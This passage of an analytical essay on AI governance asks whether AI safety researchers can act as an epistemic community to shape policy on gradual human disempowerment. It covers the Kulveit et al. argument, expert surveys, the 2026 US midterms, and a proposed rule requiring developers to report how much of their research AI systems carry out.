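Their more recent example is a fatal crash in 2018 involving a self-driving Uber car. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for the car to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Hiring better engineers would not have removed these pressures.

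The Uber crash was also an accident, so the categories overlap. The structural category is very broad too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include unstable nuclear deterrence, monopolies and lost privacy in it, so two specialists can agree that AI poses structural risks while having different dangers in mind. Testing Haas's conditions requires a more specific claim, and gradual disempowerment is a good candidate because its proponents have set out the causal steps.

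### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. They start from the premise that people keep institutions roughly in line with their interests both deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts, and simply because institutions cannot run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and workers have received around 60 per cent of its output for over a century. Companies therefore have to sell things people want and offer jobs they will take.

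Governments also rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues contrast such states with "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens.

AI could make many governments more like rentier states. If machines did most of the work, tax revenue would come mainly from the profits of AI companies. If machines also did the policing and fighting, a government would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. Elections could continue, but politicians would lose less by ignoring voters. Each ministry or firm that replaced its staff with cheaper machines would be acting sensibly by its own standards, and those that refused would fall behind.

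Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could use one institution to protect themselves from another. Companies can spend their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising. A government could tax those companies and pay everyone an income, but households would then rely on a state that no longer depended on them.

The comparison with oil states gives the argument limited historical support. Norway has large oil revenues and still answers to its voters, probably because it was a democracy before it found oil. Established institutions might likewise last long after governments stopped needing people's work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose influence. Falling wages or political unrest could interrupt that progress by reducing sales or scaring off investors.

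### Where the experts agree on causes

In late 2025, 272 specialists rated 24 AI risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which panellists see how the others answered and then reconsider their own answers. MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the five risks the specialists expected to do the most severe harm by 2030. These include competition between developers or countries and the centralisation of power, which are both structural risks.

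The loss of human agency and autonomy, a separate risk and the one closest to gradual disempowerment, did not make the top five. The panel could have thought it serious but distant, since five years may be too short for a gradual process to cause its worst harm. The panel's agreement that power could become too concentrated does not mean that it accepts the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because a few people gaining power is different from people in general losing it to machines.

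Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They found that expert opinion on the likelihood of AI systems actively escaping control "varies greatly". In a footnote to that discussion, they mention passive loss of control, which could happen if people came to rely on AI for too many decisions. Elsewhere, they describe the idea that individual losses of autonomy could add up to broader damage to society as "highly speculative". Yet Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, belonged to the writing group.

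So did Sayash Kapoor, who had argued the other side in a well-known essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), with Arvind Narayanan, one of the group's senior advisers. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly, and that people can remain in control throughout. They expect much human work to consist of supervising AI. They also doubt that competition generally rewards recklessness, and point out that self-driving car companies with poor safety records have tended to drop out. Uber, which later sold its self-driving unit, fits that pattern as well as it fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's.

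Narayanan and Kapoor worry about inequality and concentrated power. They differ from Kulveit and colleagues mainly over how fast organisations will hand decisions to AI, and whether they could take those decisions back. The evidence Bengio and colleagues had by December 2025 doesn't clearly support either side. Americans had adopted AI faster than they adopted the internet or the personal computer, but studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. Other research did find fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

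Foreign policy specialists similarly agree on some questions and disagree on others. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 75 per cent of respondents expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments by 2035. Respondents split almost evenly on whether a few actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced AI. Specialists thus broadly worry about where power is going, but they do not agree on an explanation detailed enough for a minister to work out which policy would change its direction.

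### No agreed way to measure lost influence

Atmospheric scientists disagreed about forecasts, but they all accepted a measurement of ozone. Researchers have no comparable measurement of human influence. Bengio and colleagues say the field lacks methods for detecting a society-wide loss of autonomy, or even an agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several measures, including workers' share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, which they treat as a sign of whether people can still understand their own laws. Each could change for reasons other than AI, as laws were getting longer well before AI could draft them.

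A hypothetical example shows how income figures could mislead. Suppose national income is 1,000 billion and workers receive 60 per cent of it, or 600 billion. AI then triples national income to 3,000 billion, while workers' share falls to 25 per cent, or 750 billion. Workers' total income has risen by 25 per cent, and most of the usual statistics look excellent. Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment will point to the fall in workers' share, while a sceptic will point to the rise in their income. Both are citing correct figures, but they have not agreed in advance which figures would prove either of them wrong.

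Without such an agreement, nobody can apply Haas's test of whether experts withdraw when findings undermine their causal beliefs.

### From a diagnosis to a policy request

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence and researching how whole societies could stay in line with human interests. Their examples include requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs, the more companies and countries will try to get around it.

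Other researchers have not agreed on specific policies for these risks either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread automation could leave people unable to afford basic necessities. It finds that much of the response would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs, which covers most of economic and social policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records agreement among researchers from many countries, but on what to study rather than which policies to adopt.

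Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that an international rule on AI would need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish violations. They cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rival governments can cooperate on a structural problem. But the ozone negotiators could list the chemicals to cut, while specialists in gradual disempowerment are still defining the problem.

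### AI safety researchers as an epistemic community

Research on AI safety specialists has usually focused on how they form a community rather than which policies they have changed. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They trace the field's ideas to the study of threats to human survival, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight). They conclude that the community's social life and its research reinforce each other, and that members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

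They define an epistemic community more loosely than Haas does, as one with "clearly-defined shared values and methods of knowledge production". This covers two of his four elements and leaves out causal beliefs and a policy aim. They also chose not to study in depth the AI ethics researchers who focus on present-day harms, so they cannot show whether the safety community is unusually united or influential. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety specialists and found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might think.

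*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues to warn that a small, trusting group can come to think alike and still have a large influence on policy. It proposes a code that would require researchers to document their work so that outsiders could check it. The problem is more pressing for structural risks because they depend on politics and economics, which many safety researchers did not train in. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called in 2019 for social scientists and historians to join the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* also says the work needs economists, political scientists and anthropologists.

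*Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a thesis on the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, comes closer to testing experts' influence. Kalish finds that the safety community had many features of an epistemic community in both countries, but that great-power rivalry kept it from having a lasting effect. If he is right, experts will find it especially hard to influence policy on structural risks, because the competition they warn about also gives governments a reason to ignore them.

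### Who has the government's ear

Safety specialists have had real access to governments, although much of their access in Washington ended in 2025. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American and British institutes recruited well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. These posts suit people who test models, but testing one model can't show whether a legislature is becoming less responsive to voters.

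Officials also have other worries. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security specialists. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that they ranked misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, as the most important AI threat to American security. Experts on gradual disempowerment therefore face a problem similar to that of the Czech health experts, since the officials they need to convince may listen politely without wanting their advice.

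There is no good count of how many safety specialists work for AI companies, but the *International AI Safety Report* offers a small sample. None of its more than 30 named writers lists a major AI developer as an employer, but 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed it. The writers decided which comments to accept. This is a reasonable way to check facts, and the report makes no policy recommendations that a company could weaken. *Gradual Disempowerment* also has writers mostly from universities and non-profit organisations, with one from a British government research agency.

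Researchers who are independent of the companies lack some of the companies' knowledge. The companies also have their own access to political leaders. Brandt and Segal note that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral joined national leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026, and that the specialists they surveyed feared regulatory capture. A researcher in Prague or Toronto who wants a government to limit automation would compete for its attention with the companies selling it.

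### What voters cared about in 2026

By late 2026, AI was no longer an obscure subject in the United States. In the November midterm elections, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests over whether to restrict it, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed building data centres nearby. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that groups that spent heavily to support faster AI development struggled to turn the money into victories.

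Poll results seem to conflict on how much this mattered. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a webinar reported on by Mills that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1 per cent. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue for them. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. A voter who cares about prices, health care and data centres can call all three top issues, but may name only prices as the main reason for a vote. Many Americans therefore have opinions about AI and will vote on it when it appears on the ballot, but few choose a party because of it.

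Much of this concern is about effects on people's own lives. A person may oppose a data centre because it could raise electricity bills or use a lot of water, and would object for the same reasons if the data centre had nothing to do with AI. A September poll, reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), found that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the previous year. Concern about jobs is closer to concern about gradual disempowerment, because the loss of paid work is an early step in the argument for that risk. But a worker who fears unemployment mostly wants an income, and a government could provide one while that worker's political influence continued to shrink.

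The best direct comparison is a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about threats to human survival did worst in every demographic group. The paper behind the test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), also finds little strong evidence that prominent experts' warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. The reported results do not cover gradual disempowerment, but it is at least as abstract as extinction and lacks a single frightening event.

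Some voters may feel part of the concern about structural AI risks without using the term. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the webinar where Buchanan also spoke that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one specific thing that AI was doing. This is one adviser's impression, and people have said similar things about globalisation and social media. But it suggests that the experts' worry would not be wholly foreign to the public.

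CFG proposes using everyday concerns to create political demand for structural measures. But governments could satisfy those concerns without reducing structural risks. Keeping a data centre out of a county, for example, does not slow the replacement of officials by software, and the company can build it elsewhere. An alarming event might not help either. More than 70 per cent of the specialists whom Brandt and Segal surveyed thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for better governance, but the resulting rules would naturally focus on accidents rather than structural risks.

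### A reporting rule for automated AI research

Experts would have a better chance with a narrow measure, such as a law requiring the largest AI developers to tell a regulator how much of their research is done by AI systems. People could support such a law without accepting the whole disempowerment argument, because if AI speeds up the work of improving AI, governments and courts will have less time to adjust to each new system. Bengio and colleagues say that automated research could bring loss-of-control scenarios closer. Outsiders see the change late because, according to the same paper, the leading companies have more capable systems in-house than they sell.

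People who disagree about the future could support such a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty by collecting evidence on how people use AI and how it fails, and the companies' internal figures might show that they are right about slow change. According to *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), the safety community has succeeded by offering practical measures that governments can add to existing regulation, and the rule would fit that approach.

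The experts would still have to agree on what to count. A company might report that AI writes nearly all its code, which sounds dramatic but says little about the pace of research. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times faster, and nothing else changes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose coding used to take 40 per cent of research time at one company, and AI does it ten times faster. Research speeds up only 1.6 times, because people still do the other 60 per cent at the old pace. At a second company, AI also plans and analyses most experiments, so it does 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, and research speeds up 5.3 times. Both companies could truthfully say that AI writes nearly all their code. A useful rule would have to cover the whole research process, including the time from idea to result.

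Companies would have most of the influence over these details. They hold the information, as banks did, and they can object that the figures would reveal trade secrets. In Culpepper's terms this is quiet politics, and a regulator might end up with accurate but useless reports. But reporting costs little for a company that spends billions on research, so its managers have more reason to weaken the requirement than to oppose it outright. Experts with steady access to a regulator could plausibly get a reporting requirement adopted without public pressure.

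The benefit is also limited because reporting does not change anyone's incentives. Published figures could even intensify the race if one company learned that a rival's research had become five times faster. A confidential report would avoid that, but the public would then depend on a few officials to notice a problem and act on it.

### Why redistribution cannot stay quiet

A government that wanted to preserve people's economic influence might have to redistribute a very large amount of income. In the invented economy, returning workers' share to 60 per cent would mean moving 1,050 billion a year, or 35 per cent of national income, from the owners of capital to workers. The country could easily afford this, and the owners would still have 1,200 billion, three times as much as before AI. But they would have a strong financial reason to resist.

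| Condition | Reports on automated research | Broad redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Shared causal beliefs | Fairly likely, since sceptics also want evidence | Weak, since economists disagree about AI's effect on wages |
| Tests of validity | Possible if experts agree on what to count | Disputed, since the same figures support opposite conclusions |
| Specific request | A short list of facts to report | Many rival taxes, payments and ownership schemes |
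| Access needed | A regulator and a few legislators | The head of government, the finance ministry and a majority in the legislature |
| Opposition | Companies protecting secrets | Owners of capital and other taxpayers |
| Public concern | Probably unnecessary | Almost certainly necessary |

Expertise would help less here even if the experts were united. Economists can estimate how a tax would affect investment, but they have no special authority on how much of a country's income its workers should have. Radaelli's distinction applies, since questions of who gains and who loses bring in parties and voters. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if only some countries give up income to protect people's influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

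A law giving people shared ownership of AI companies could provide an income that a government could not so easily withdraw, but it would be just as hard to pass quietly.

### The democratic objection

Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which people still vote but the important decisions no longer depend on them. A policy that a few specialists and officials settle among themselves would be a small step in that direction, whatever its content. Experts who took this route would be trying to protect the public's influence without involving the public. Kulveit and colleagues also call for faster and more representative democratic processes, which are hard to reconcile with a strategy that relies on voters not paying attention.

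Delegating risk to specialists is ordinary in other fields. MIT draws a comparison with aviation and medicines, where the public bears most of the danger and engineers, manufacturers and regulators bear most of the responsibility. Passengers can leave wing inspections to specialists because they all want the aircraft to stay up. People do not agree in the same way on how much influence they should keep, and protecting it will often mean giving up some of the wealth that AI could produce. Some might reasonably accept less say in exchange for more wealth while others would refuse, and technical expertise cannot settle which choice is right.

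The best reply is that experts can begin a process that elected bodies later judge. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted work on norms and institutions to start while the subject was calm, so that governments would not have to argue about how to decide when a decision was due. American officials proposed deep cuts in CFCs when few voters were thinking about ozone, and the Senate later had to approve the treaty. A direct popular vote would not obviously do better. Kulveit and colleagues point out that giving voters more direct power would make a state more vulnerable to whatever shapes their opinions, which could increasingly be AI.

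The strength of this reply depends on what the experts start. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule with little harm, and it can include an expiry date that forces a new vote. An international agency with its own powers, or a tax that half the population had come to depend on, would be much harder to undo. The first proposal also tends to set the terms of later debate, so elected bodies would not be judging from a neutral starting point.

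If Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments will gradually have less reason to respond to their citizens, a promise that elected bodies will judge the policy later also becomes less reliable each year. A reporting rule would therefore be easier to defend if the figures went to legislators as well as regulators, with a summary for the public, while voters could still make legislators act on the information.
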